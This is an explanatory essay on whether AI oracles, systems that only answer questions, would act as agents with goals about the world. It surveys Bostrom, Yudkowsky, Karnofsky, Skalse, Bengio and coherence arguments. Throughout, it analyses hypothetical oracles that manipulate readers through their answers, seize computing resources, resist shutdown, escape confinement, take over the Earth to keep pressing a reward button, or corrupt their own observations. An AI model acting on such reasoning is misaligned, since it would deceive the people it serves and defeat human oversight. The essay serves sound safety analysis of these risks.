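# Whether AI oracles are agents with goals about the world

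## What is an AI oracle, and what would make it an agent?

An AI oracle is a system that only answers questions. It has no robot arm, no bank account and no permission to send email. If someone asks it which of two bridge designs will hold, it returns an answer, and anything that happens next happens because a person acted on that answer. People who worry about very capable AI have repeatedly proposed oracles as a cautious way of using it. Others reply that an oracle could still have goals about the outside world and choose its answers to further them.

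The name "oracle" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ross Andersen, who profiled Bostrom for the magazine *Aeon*, traces it to the Oracle of Delphi, the priestess who in Greek myth passed on Apollo's wisdom in cryptic verse. The idea was familiar enough by 2008 that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, what people usually say when they reinvent it.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the proposal at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They discussed ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, physical confinement ("boxing"), and the difficulty of programming a system to only answer questions. They also considered the risk that a clever oracle might manipulate the people using it. They concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI, but that it remains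 potentially dangerous. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, says "probably" instead of "might", which is slightly stronger than the published abstract supports.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with three other kinds of AI, which Katja Grace lists in her chapter summary, *Superintelligence 15* (2014). A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly pursuing very long-range objectives. A tool is software that works out a result and displays it, without using the result to pursue a goal. The usual example is a route planner. It scores the possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one, but nothing in the program is designed to get the driver to take it. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another.

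Bostrom thought that each of these kinds of AI could more or less do the work of the others, and that anyone who can build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable AI as well. He also saw little point in keeping a genie tightly confined, since its builders might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints, which would mean using it as an oracle.

On Bostrom's account, an oracle could be a tool with no goals or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. He counted the pocket calculator, which nobody thinks has goals, as a narrow oracle with superhuman ability. The word "oracle" therefore describes what a system is allowed to do but leaves open why it gives its answers.

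Some writers answer the question by definition. *Oracle AI* reports a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, based on an old draft by the researcher Daniel Dewey, in which only goal-oriented agents are true AIs. A question-answering machine without goals would then be a calculator of outputs, not an AI. This definition leaves open the substantive issue of whether such a machine could answer hard questions well enough to be worth building.

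### What makes a system an agent

An agent is a system that selects its outputs because of what they bring about in the world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test, under which a system is an agent if it would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, even if it fits perfectly, because it does not lie there in order to stop the water and would stay as it was if the pipe were wider.

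Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse sets off left or right, but there is ice, and one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese lies on the right nine times in ten. Give the outcome "mouse gets cheese" the number 1 and every other outcome 0. A rule of this sort, which gives each possible outcome a number, is a utility function. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that action:

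EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

The expected utility of going right is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and that of going left is 0.30, so a mouse that maximises expected utility goes right. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, it goes left instead, and this change of behaviour marks it as an agent.

The test gives less obvious results for machines. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, its thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Anyone asking whether an oracle is an agent therefore has to specify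 which they mean, the finished system or the process that produced it.

Unlike the mouse, which cares about cheese, an oracle with a utility function might care about something much closer to its job, but this would not confine its concerns to that job. Two more terms help explain why. A world state is how the whole world is at one moment, and a world history is how the world goes over all moments, including the system's own outputs.

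Take a forecaster whose utility function gives 1 to every history in which its forecast matches what happens, and 0 to the rest. On Monday a town asks it whether the petrol stations will run dry by Saturday. Suppose that if the forecaster announces "no shortage", the stations have an 80 per cent chance of keeping enough fuel. That announcement has an expected utility of 0.8. Suppose also that the announcement "shortage" would send drivers out to fill their tanks, and so make a shortage 95 per cent likely. Its expected utility is 0.95. The town hoped that the forecaster would raise its score by studying the delivery schedules and changing its forecast to fit the facts. But the utility function counts a match however it comes about, and here the surest way to get one is to change the facts to fit the forecast. (The value attaches to histories because the match is a fact about Monday and Saturday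 together. Saturday's state alone need not contain it.)

A forecaster of this kind would also have instrumental goals, meaning things it wants as a means to something else. If it values matches over its whole future, it has a use for more computers and better sensors, and it has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't make forecasts while off. Researchers expect agents with very different aims to converge on much the same instrumental goals, because these help with almost any aim concerning the world. *Oracle AI* gives an extreme case in which an oracle with the goal of having correct beliefs might work out that it would answer better after converting all the matter outside its box, including everyone on Earth, into computing hardware.

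The argument that a system will seek resources and resist shutdown applies only if the system cares about outcomes. A pocket calculator would run longer on a bigger battery, but nobody expects it to try to get one, because nothing in it compares a future with the battery to a future without it.

### Two ways of training

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than write its behaviour line by line, and much of the dispute about oracles depends on how they train it.

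In supervised learning, engineers collect inputs, such as chest X-rays, and pair each with a label giving the correct answer, such as 1 if doctors later confirmed a tumour and 0 if they did not. The model is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers. It turns an X-ray into an output, say 0.6, and the loss measures how far that output is from the label. If the label is 1 and the loss is the squared difference, the loss is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which small change to each adjustable number would lower the loss, and makes those changes. The model might now output 0.61 for the same X-ray, with a loss of about 0.152. Training repeats this step many times. Deployment follows training. Engineers typically freeze the numbers, and doctors give the model X-rays whose correct answers nobody knows yet.

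The doctors set the labels before the model produced any output. An output of 0.9 instead of 0.6 doesn't affect the patient, so during training the loss falls only when the output moves towards the label.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs lead to more reward, including reward that comes from the outputs' effects. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025) describes how developers use it to make chatbots. They have the model generate thousands of responses, and they reward the helpful ones and penalise the rest. Developers apply the same method to mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, where they reward the whole series of actions that reaches a solution. In these problems, the model's earlier actions change the situation in which it takes later ones, and training favours the sequences that work.

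Dewey, then a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, told Andersen a story about an oracle of this type. Its builders press a button on its side whenever it solves an engineering problem, expecting it to solve more problems to earn more presses. But its goal is to get as many presses as possible over the entire future, and giving good answers is only one way to do that. For a long time it works well, and people come to rely on it. Then someone asks for a cure for a rare disease. The oracle supplies a gene sequence, which the laboratory uses to print a microscopic factory that the oracle controls. Soon machines cover much of the Earth, pressing the button and guarding it against threats, especially humans.

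The story is a thought experiment. It assumes that training by reward produces a system that aims at reward itself, over an unlimited future, but such training might instead produce a set of habits that happened to earn reward. The story still illustrates how an oracle could get its factory without doing anything except answer questions.

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, begin with a stage called pre-training that is much like supervised learning. The model receives a stretch of text that someone has already written and assigns probabilities to the possible next words, or pieces of words. The word that actually comes next serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand. Loss and gradient descent work as they did with the X-rays, and the model's guesses cannot change the text.

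Pre-training is only the first stage, though. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, explains that the most powerful systems first learn to imitate vast amounts of human text and then receive rewards for answers that users approve. A chatbot that only answers questions therefore works as an oracle, but its training combines imitation with rewards. This makes its behavior, good or bad, hard to use as evidence of how a system trained only on fixed labels would behave.

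### The two positions

One side of the debate holds that a capable oracle is an agent whose actions are sentences. Hard questions have a few right answers among an enormous number of wrong ones, and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a system needs goals even to decide how to search for the right ones. On this view, a capable oracle is best modelled as having a utility function over world states or world histories. It can affect the world only through its answers, so it will give whichever answers lead to the histories it ranks highest. The petrol forecaster is a simple example, and a more capable oracle would understand its readers better and have more ways to bring about what it values.

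The opposing argument is that a system trained only on fixed labels need not want anything beyond its output. Gradient descent strengthens whatever brings the system's outputs closer to those labels. No output lowers the loss by changing the world, so training does not favour a concern with changing it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) takes this side and proposes a "Scientist AI" that forms causal theories to explain data and uses them to compute the probabilities of answers. According to the paper, this system is like a pre-trained language model in that it does not act to push its environment towards a preferred state. The paper allows that it might still acquire agentic properties, by deliberate modification or by accident. LawZero is warier still about ordinary language models, and names the imitation of human drives as one way they could acquire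 unwanted goals. These advocates of non-agentic AI therefore do not regard every system that learns by prediction as safe.

Much practical policy depends on who is right, because if capable oracles are agents, confining them to answers removes little of the danger. Andersen imagines the most careful confinement possible, with the oracle in a vault in the Alaskan wilderness, surrounded by explosives and a metal cage that blocks radio signals, able to output only "yes" or "no", and perhaps reset after every question. Dewey objected that the builders would still have made a very intelligent enemy and put it in a cage. Even the reset might fail, because the oracle needs information about the world to answer questions. From that information it might notice that people were using technologies they could not have invented alone, and conclude that it had answered questions before.

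If capable oracles need not be agents, they may offer a safer way to use powerful AI, because people would not have to contain a system that might work against them. Bengio hopes this is the case. He told TIME that we don't have to choose between building agentic systems and giving up AI's benefits, and that a system that understands and predicts could advance science without the risk of escaping human control. As Bostrom pointed out, people could still misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended, and they might ask it to design an agent.

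## Does finding good answers already require goals?

Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that even the search for answers needs goals. People who propose oracles often treat goals as optional, but if he was right, any capable oracle would be goal-directed, whether or not its builders intended it. His argument begins with how rare good answers are.

### A small target

Suppose an oracle's answers are 100 characters long and each character is a letter or a space. There are 27^100 such strings, or about 10^143, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Even if a trillion of them were good answers to the question of how to build a better battery, the chance of typing one at random would be about 1 in 10^131. Yudkowsky measures what he calls optimisation pressure in roughly this way, by how small a target a process can hit in a large space of possibilities. On that measure, an oracle that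 regularly answers hard questions well exerts a lot of pressure.

To hit the target, the system needs to plan what to learn, reduce its raw data to what matters, and choose one of the possible answers. Yudkowsky thought it would also have to improve its own code to become very intelligent. Each of these tasks is also a small target, since a random arrangement of the computer's memory would do none of them. The goal of answering the question therefore leads to subgoals, such as finding efficient ways to tackle the problem, acquiring information and writing better code.

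Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because they often don't notice their own goals. A man who tells a stranger that it is 7:30 doesn't feel that he is pursuing anything. But he wanted to answer, so he turned his head, a skill he learned as an infant, and looked at a watch he had bought.

The fact that good answers are rare among possible answers doesn't by itself show that finding them requires goals. A calculator that multiplies two 50-digit numbers finds the one right answer among about 10^100 candidates, yet it has no subgoals, because it follows a procedure its designers already knew to be correct. The argument is stronger when nobody knows such a procedure. A system that has to work out how to design a better battery must choose between approaches, and it will choose them based on where they lead.

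Yudkowsky was willing to let readers quibble about the word "goal" as long as they accepted that there is very strong pressure towards good answers. But that pressure poses the kind of danger he describes only if some of it acts on the world outside the computation, and counting strings can't establish whether it does.

### A program that only reports

Holden Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He objected, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps. He granted that one could fit a utility function to its behaviour, as one could to any behaviour, but said that no such function guides the software, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver. He found Yudkowsky's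 passage about small targets vague, and thought it failed to address the fact that ordinary software gives good answers while running as a tool.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints this part of the critique, includes his more exact version of the distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. Programmers can usually choose between the two. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its top candidate answers with their scores. Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe a program that only displays its results as "wanting" anything.

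He also complained that other writers had built the opposite conclusion into their definitions. People often cited a 2008 paper by Omohundro to him as proof that advanced AI would have certain goals, but the paper defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Drexler (2019) similarly wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence have typically assumed a rational agent directed by a utility function, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision makers.

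Karnofsky had already sketched his kind of tool as a short program, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and major donor to the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released the exchange. In simplified form, the program runs as follows:

```
1  U = utility function built from the user's request
2  for each possible action a:
3      outcome = predict(a, data)
4      score = U(outcome)
5      if score is the highest so far, best = a
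6  report(best)
```

Lines 2 to 5 find the action a with the highest value of U(predict(a, data)). The mouse in the previous section does much the same when it compares left with right, but it then moves, while the program only displays its result.

Line 1 turns a request into a utility function. Karnofsky assumed the program would do this about as well as a person listening to what someone wants. He accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. The user would then see an unsuitable plan on the screen and could change the request.

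Line 2 involves more than it appears to, because no computer could try every possible action. Yudkowsky (2012) answered the critique in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, pointing out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. He used Rubik's Cube to show how hard it can be to find a good shortcut. It took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 moves or fewer. An oracle that could improve on human solutions to problems like this would have to do original research in computer science and write its own programs. Such a planner would do much more than loop through a list.

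Tallinn located the danger in line 3, the prediction step. Karnofsky regarded prediction as the only step that needed more than people and computers could already do, and Tallinn thought this made it possible to hide every difficulty there. A system might have to take actions in order to predict well. For instance, it might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce an answer or to test whether the answer was correct. Tallinn proposed that anyone who believes they have designed a safe oracle should say what it would do if someone asked it a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP (an open problem about which puzzles computers can solve quickly), and explain what guarantees that the computation has no harmful side effects.

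Karnofsky answered that predicting is different from acting, since people routinely estimate the consequences of actions without carrying them out when they compare options. He pictured line 3 as a formula that takes in data and returns a forecast, and he did not see at what point in that calculation the computer would start to interfere with the world. In his design, the data set was also fixed. If more data would improve the program's results, it could display a message explaining why, and people would decide whether to collect the data. Programmers might also give the program a short list of safe ways to fetch data itself.

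Lines 4 and 5 are simple arithmetic. Tallinn noted, however, that almost every AI system contains a part explicitly designed to maximise something, which he thought made it hard to define a class of AI without goals. Yudkowsky's main objection to the design was to line 6.

### How the program explains itself

Google Maps can report a route by drawing it on a map, but other results are harder to show. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended moving a pawn, the full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. No player could read it, so if the player is to learn why the move is good, something has to select what to show. Suppose the designers ask for an explanation that the user will understand. To program this, they have to make "understand" precise, and Yudkowsky suggests what they would be likely to write. The program models the user and the world, predicts how closely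 the user's beliefs will correspond to reality after each possible explanation, and picks the explanation with the closest correspondence:

best message = the m that maximises match(user's beliefs after reading m, what is true)

To explain its result, the program searches over messages and scores each one by its effect on a person. This makes the part that explains the result an agent in the sense of the previous section, even if the part that worked out the result is not.

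Yudkowsky illustrates the trouble with an example adapted from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program replies that he cannot get rid of it, that he will unavoidably die soon, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and kills himself. The disease is gone and the cure cost nothing, so the program has met the request as stated. The patient's belief that he would die soon was also accurate, because the message changed the facts, as the petrol forecaster's did.

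Other scoring rules go wrong in other ways. If the program scores messages by how well things turn out for the user, it may tell him something false because believing it will lead him to a good result. If it scores them by how happy he is afterwards, a message that talks him into taking drugs could score highly. Yudkowsky argued that the English phrase "just make suggestions" becomes more dangerous when someone tries to turn it into mathematics. He did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

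Whether Karnofsky's program would harm the patient depends on what "action" means in line 3. The program predicts what follows from an action, but a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that "action" could mean something people do or the program's own output.

The program's code looks the same whether "action" means something people do or the program's own output. If it means something people do, the candidates include taking a drug, having an operation and doing nothing. Suicide might still rank first if line 1 produced a bad utility function, since it removes the disease at no cost, but the program would display that recommendation and the patient would see the mistake. If "action" means the program's own output, the candidates are sentences on a screen, and the predicted outcome of each includes how the patient reacts to it. Telling him that he is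 doomed could be useful to the program only in this second case.

Karnofsky thought that explaining the answers wouldn't require a utility function either. In a comment under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he described how to use AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as a tool. The program would calculate AIXI's best policy, then use one fixed procedure to print it in readable form and another to answer questions about the policy's effects. It would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would study the printout, adjust the program if the policy looked destructive, and carry out the policy by other means once they were satisfied.

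Yudkowsky replied that AIXI was a poor basis for this, because its internal model of the world could take any form and its plans are bare strings of outputs, which no fixed procedure could put into human terms. He also argued that people who ask about a plan's effects mean the effects they care about. If a plan freed up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music, a system that didn't know people value music might not mention this, and no system could finish listing every effect of every plan. He allowed that someone might build a planning oracle whose thoughts people could read, or could translate without reasoning about what readers understand, but he expected this to be hard at the least.

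Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't think as people do either, and that he couldn't understand a dump of its calculations, yet its developers had found a way to display the result that anyone can follow. This is a fair reply for problems where the designers know in advance what users will need to see. It is weaker for a plan that nobody foresaw, with effects that nobody thought to list. Designers can always keep the form of the explanation fixed, but users may then understand less of what the oracle has found. The developers of today's chatbots instead reward answers that people approve of, so they select explanations partly by their effect on readers.

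### Solving problems and steering the world

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a tool's search for answers can itself be dangerous. If the tool's methods are sophisticated enough, Bostrom argues, it will plan which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It will judge such plans by a criterion, such as the probability of finding a good enough solution in the time allowed. It may then come across a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it.

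Suppose the software has a week to find an answer and a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time on its own machine. Using a thousand extra machines would improve its odds, and so would preventing anyone from switching it off before it finishes. A plan that included either step could easily score well if the software ranks plans by their chance of success.

Karnofsky's separation of calculating a recommendation from carrying it out gives only partial protection here. People review the final recommendation, but a program ordinarily carries out its search plan without asking anyone to approve each step. The fixed data set rules out search plans that gather more data, but not those that acquire more computers.

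Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of “optimizer”*, objected that Bostrom's argument jumps without explanation from software that is very good at organising its own computation to software that seizes computers and removes people. The word “optimiser” can mean a system that solves an optimisation problem or one that pushes its surroundings in some direction. Skalse had seen no good argument that enough skill at solving problems would lead a system to steer the world, and could not think of one. He suspected that parts of *Dreams of Friendliness* also switch between the two meanings.

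His example of a system that solves problems without steering anything is a linear-program solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of a simple sum under fixed limits. Say a workshop makes chairs at a profit of £20 each and tables at £50. A chair takes one board and one hour of work, and a table takes two boards and three hours. The workshop has 100 boards and 120 hours. With x chairs and y tables, the solver maximises 20x + 50y while keeping x + 2y at or below 100 and x + 3y at or below 120. Making only chairs or only tables yields at most £2,000. The best plan is 60 chairs and 20 tables, which yields £2,200.

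One more board would raise the profit by £10, to £2,210, and many solvers will calculate that £10 gain. But the solver does nothing to get another board, because the limit of 100 is part of the problem it is solving, and a plan that used 101 would be a wrong answer. A faster computer would solve larger problems of the same kind, but it would still do nothing to get more boards. Skalse adds that a solver connected to the controls of a simulated world would not normally steer that world, because there is no reason to expect its outputs to push events in any particular direction.

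He also describes the reverse case, a simple reinforcement learner that steers its surroundings without running any search. A program could replace the mouse on the ice and store two numbers, one for left and one for right, which both start at 0. After each attempt, it moves the number for the direction it chose a tenth of the way towards the reward, which is 1 if it got the cheese and 0 if it didn't. As long as it tries both directions often enough, the numbers come to hover around 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left, the expected utilities of the two moves. The program then mostly goes right. If someone moves the cheese, the numbers drift the other way and the program changes direction. It steers towards cheese by checking which number is larger, without imagining outcomes or comparing plans.

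So a system can search very well without steering anything, and it can also steer without searching. The difficult cases lie between these examples. A commenter on Skalse's post imagined describing the whole world as one enormous logical formula and asking a very powerful solver for the actions that would achieve some goal, which seemed to the commenter much more like steering. Someone then asked how to classify the solver if it found the plan but did not carry it out, and the commenter was inclined to group it with ordinary solvers again. Karnofsky's program likewise finds plans without carrying them out.

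### Every computation is physical

Another commenter rejected Skalse's distinction altogether, arguing that a computer runs circuits whose behaviour corresponds to an algorithm, not the abstract algorithm itself. On this view, a solver is always rearranging matter, and it only seems confined to its problem because engineers have built guardrails that might fail.

Skalse had expected an objection like this and asked readers to compare a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. Both are physical, but they plainly differ. Power doesn't explain the difference, because the harmless computer might be the better solver.

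Yudkowsky had used the same physical fact in *Dreams of Friendliness* against a different proposal, a utility function that assigns minus infinity to any effect on the world except through the oracle's answers. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything nearby, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. Every option would then score minus infinity, so the function would give the oracle no way to choose. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can build an oracle with no side effects, but not to think that an oracle picks its answers for the sake of those effects. The solver warms the room, but it would return 60 chairs and 20 tables whatever effects that warmth had.

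A third commenter found a case where the physical details do matter. Suppose an AI looks for the program that will answer a question fastest, and judges programs by how long they actually take to run. One program might make the circuits emit radio waves that reach a nearby router, use the internet to steal money and have faster hardware delivered, and so finish early. An AI that could predict this would choose that program, and would then be changing the world to solve its problem. The commenter's remedy was to have the AI estimate speed with a fixed formula, like those computer scientists use to count an algorithm's steps, so that faster hardware doesn't improve the score. Skalse agreed that much depends on the design, since a very intelligent system may contain a search procedure that is not very intelligent and has no access to the system's knowledge of the world.

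Evan Hubinger, who worked with Skalse on the theory of learned optimisers, largely accepted the distinction but thought it left out training. He agreed that a solver will not generally rewrite itself into an agent. But gradient descent can rewrite it from outside, and he thought it very likely that training would in many cases produce a mere solver early on and an agent later. If he is right, a developer who starts with a harmless solver may end up with an agent. His point is about what training tends to produce, though, and doesn't support the claim that finding good answers is enough by itself to make a system an agent.

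That claim also requires the search to range over actions in the world and not only over answers. The solver's candidates are pairs of numbers, scored by a fixed sum. In Bostrom's case the candidates are things the software could do, and their scores depend on what would really happen if it did them. Yudkowsky's explaining program also searches over actions, because displaying a sentence to a patient is an action with consequences. Harder questions give designers some reason to widen the search in this way, since an oracle that can run an experiment or rent another computer will sometimes find answers it could not have found by thinking. Karnofsky wanted the program to suggest each such step for a person to approve. This is slower, and it works only if the program chooses its suggestions without regard to how that person will react.

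## What does it mean to say that an oracle has a utility function over world states?

An oracle takes account of its readers' reactions only if it values something those reactions can affect. Writers who regard oracles as agents usually describe this by saying that an oracle has a utility function over world states. They may mean that someone can describe the oracle as maximising such a function, that its developers designed or trained it with one, or that it computes one and uses it to choose its answers. Some of these claims give much more reason than others to expect the oracle to steer events.

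### The utility function of a tide table

An observer can describe a printed tide table as maximising a function that assigns 1 to every history in which the table lists high water at 6.12, and 0 to the rest. The table's makers also used a function when they chose the numbers that minimised error. But the table computes nothing and compares no options, and it would still list 6.12 if someone built a dam across the estuary and changed the tide.

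Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, draws part of this distinction. A system may calculate the expected utility of each act and choose the act with the highest, or it may only behave as if it did.

A utility function can be fitted even to a tide table, so the fact that one fits an oracle is no reason to expect the oracle to steer events. The developers' training objective is more informative. If they reward a system for events in the world, training favours systems that influence those events. Steering is easiest to predict when a system scores its possible answers with a function that covers events outside the machine, and can foresee how each answer would change those events. Such a system will steer events whenever doing so raises the score.

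Even so, a system can steer without computing a utility function, as the learner on the ice did with its two stored numbers. The workshop's solver did compute a function, defined over chairs and tables, but it didn't steer anything. What the function covers matters as much as whether the system computes one.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The claim about description is true of every possible oracle. Take any system and write down the output it would give after each possible history of inputs and outputs. Then define a utility function over complete histories:

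U(h) = 1 if every output in h is the one the system would give at that point, and 0 otherwise

The system's own behaviour always leads to a history with a utility of 1, however the world responds, so its expected utility is 1. No other behaviour can do better, because the utility function never exceeds 1. The system therefore maximises expected utility, and the same proof works whatever the system does.

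An oracle that answers every question with "Tuesday" maximises the function that gives 1 to histories in which it always says "Tuesday" and 0 to all others. An oracle that lies in order to escape maximises the function that gives 1 to histories in which it tells those lies and 0 to all others. Every oracle has a utility function in this sense, but someone must already know how the oracle behaves to write the function down, so it can't help to predict what the oracle will do.

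### Arguments from coherence

This result matters because some researchers hoped to predict how very capable AI would behave from general principles of rational choice. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. After these swaps, it has an apple again but three pence less. A trader could repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, until the agent ran out of money.

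John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for an agent's preferences to be coherent. The agent can compare any two options. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. In that case, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which one it prefers. An agent that meets all four axioms behaves as if it maximises expected utility.

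Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimisation would remove any incoherence that people could spot, so a very capable AI should look coherent to them. Many readers took this to mean that such an AI would also pursue goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but holds that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

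Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, broadly sided with Shah after asking what utilities are assigned to. An agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If it assigns utility to world states, and could have stayed where it was, it has wasted $150. If it assigns utility to whole histories, it may prefer histories that contain round trips, and no series of choices can prove it incoherent.

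Yudkowsky used a trip like this as an example of incoherence, so he must have had preferences over states in mind. But Ngo pointed out that no coherence theorem requires preferences to be over states, and that reasonable people care about histories. An author may want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No single moment contains enough information to show whether she succeeded, since the records of earlier years may be lost or false. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, because he is older and has new memories. An agent could treat such details as immensely important without violating any axiom. Ngo later lost confidence in the exact definitions used here, but stood by the general argument.

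A utility function over world states alone can't represent even the petrol forecaster's aim. But allowing every function over histories is too broad, because then even answering "Tuesday" counts as maximizing a utility function.

One reply is that training will eliminate the strange utility functions. Reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes penalises an agent for travelling in circles, so few agents trained this way should value travelling in circles for its own sake. This is a good reason to expect such agents to care about outcomes, but it depends on how developers train them and doesn't automatically extend to an oracle trained on fixed labels.

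Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues more modestly that coherence pushes a system towards having goals but doesn't prove that it has them. Bales reaches a similar position after rejecting the simple argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility because it will avoid exploitation.

Some violations of the axioms may be odd but don't expose an agent to a guaranteed loss. For example, an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk, or any smaller one. Bales also doubts that strong competition removes every exploitable pattern. A company board of three that decides by majority vote can favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, even if each member's ranking is consistent, yet firms in ruthless markets still let their boards vote. Immunity to money pumps is worth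 little when nobody is trying to run one, and a swindler can still lie to an agent that has no circular preferences.

Bales's remaining objection, the triviality result, is that even if an advanced AI maximised expected utility, this alone would rule out no behaviour. To make predictions, researchers must restrict the utility functions the AI might have and defend the restriction with evidence, perhaps from studying current systems. One function that would matter gives 1 for every game of chess won, whenever and wherever it is played. A system that maximised it would have the same instrumental goals as a forecaster that values matches between its forecasts and outcomes over its whole future.

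### One question and four utility functions

The useful question is therefore what an oracle's utility function depends on. Suppose that on Wednesday a town asks an oracle whether the river will flood on Friday. If nobody responds to the forecast, the chance of a flood is 60 per cent. If the oracle answers "flood", the operators of a dam upstream will release water early, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent. If it answers "no flood", they will do nothing. The oracle could also answer "no flood, and the river gauge needs resetting". Technicians would then reset the gauge incorrectly, and it would show a low level on Friday whatever the river's actual level.

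The table gives the expected utility of each answer under four utility functions. Each function equals 1 if the condition at the top of its column holds and 0 if it doesn't.

| Answer | Answer fits a fixed calculation from Wednesday's data | Gauge reading matches answer | River matches answer | Town stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flood" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "No flood" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
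| "No flood, and the gauge needs resetting" | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An oracle that values only agreement with the fixed calculation says "flood", because that calculation ignores how people will respond. An oracle that values agreement with its observations says whatever gets the gauge broken. An oracle that wants its forecast to be true of the river itself has nothing to gain from breaking the gauge, but its harmless-sounding aim of being right still causes harm. It will say there will be no flood, although a flood is more likely than not, because a warning would probably prevent the flood and so turn out false.

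The oracle that wants a dry town also says "flood", but for a different reason than the oracle that only follows the calculation. If it learned that the dam had a fault and would burst if the operators released water early, it would stop giving the warning. The oracle that follows the calculation would still say "flood", because the effects of the warning don't enter its score. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, only the oracle that wants a dry town adapts to a change in the effects of its answers. Its goal is good in this case, but the town would also be relying on it to value everything else that matters.

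### An agent that prefers easy predictions

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study an agent that resembles the oracle with the gauge. They base it on AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI's set-up as a repeated exchange in which the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know at first which environment it is in, so it has to learn this from the exchange.

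Ring and Orseau replace the reward with a utility function over the history of actions and observations. Leaving out the weights that decide how much each future step counts, the value of an action is:

V(action) = Σ P(observation | history, action) × [U(new history) + V(best next action)]

The agent calculates this for every action and takes the one with the highest value. The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. Its predictions are always its honest best guesses, but it chooses its actions, and these can affect how easy the next observation is to predict.

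Ring and Orseau then give the agent a "delusion box", a device it can program to alter its observations in any way before it receives them. They argue that the agent will program the box to produce a predictable sequence, such as a constant stream of zeros. The agent then scores on every prediction but no longer observes the outside world.

Their argument depends on how many mistakes the agent must make while learning. Each wrong prediction rules out environments that together hold at least half of the remaining probability. The agent can therefore make about 20 mistakes while learning an environment to which it first gave one chance in a million, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. Learning that some kind of delusion box exists takes fewer mistakes than learning exactly how the rest of the world works. The agent can thus find the box while the world still surprises it, and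 so has a reason to use the box.

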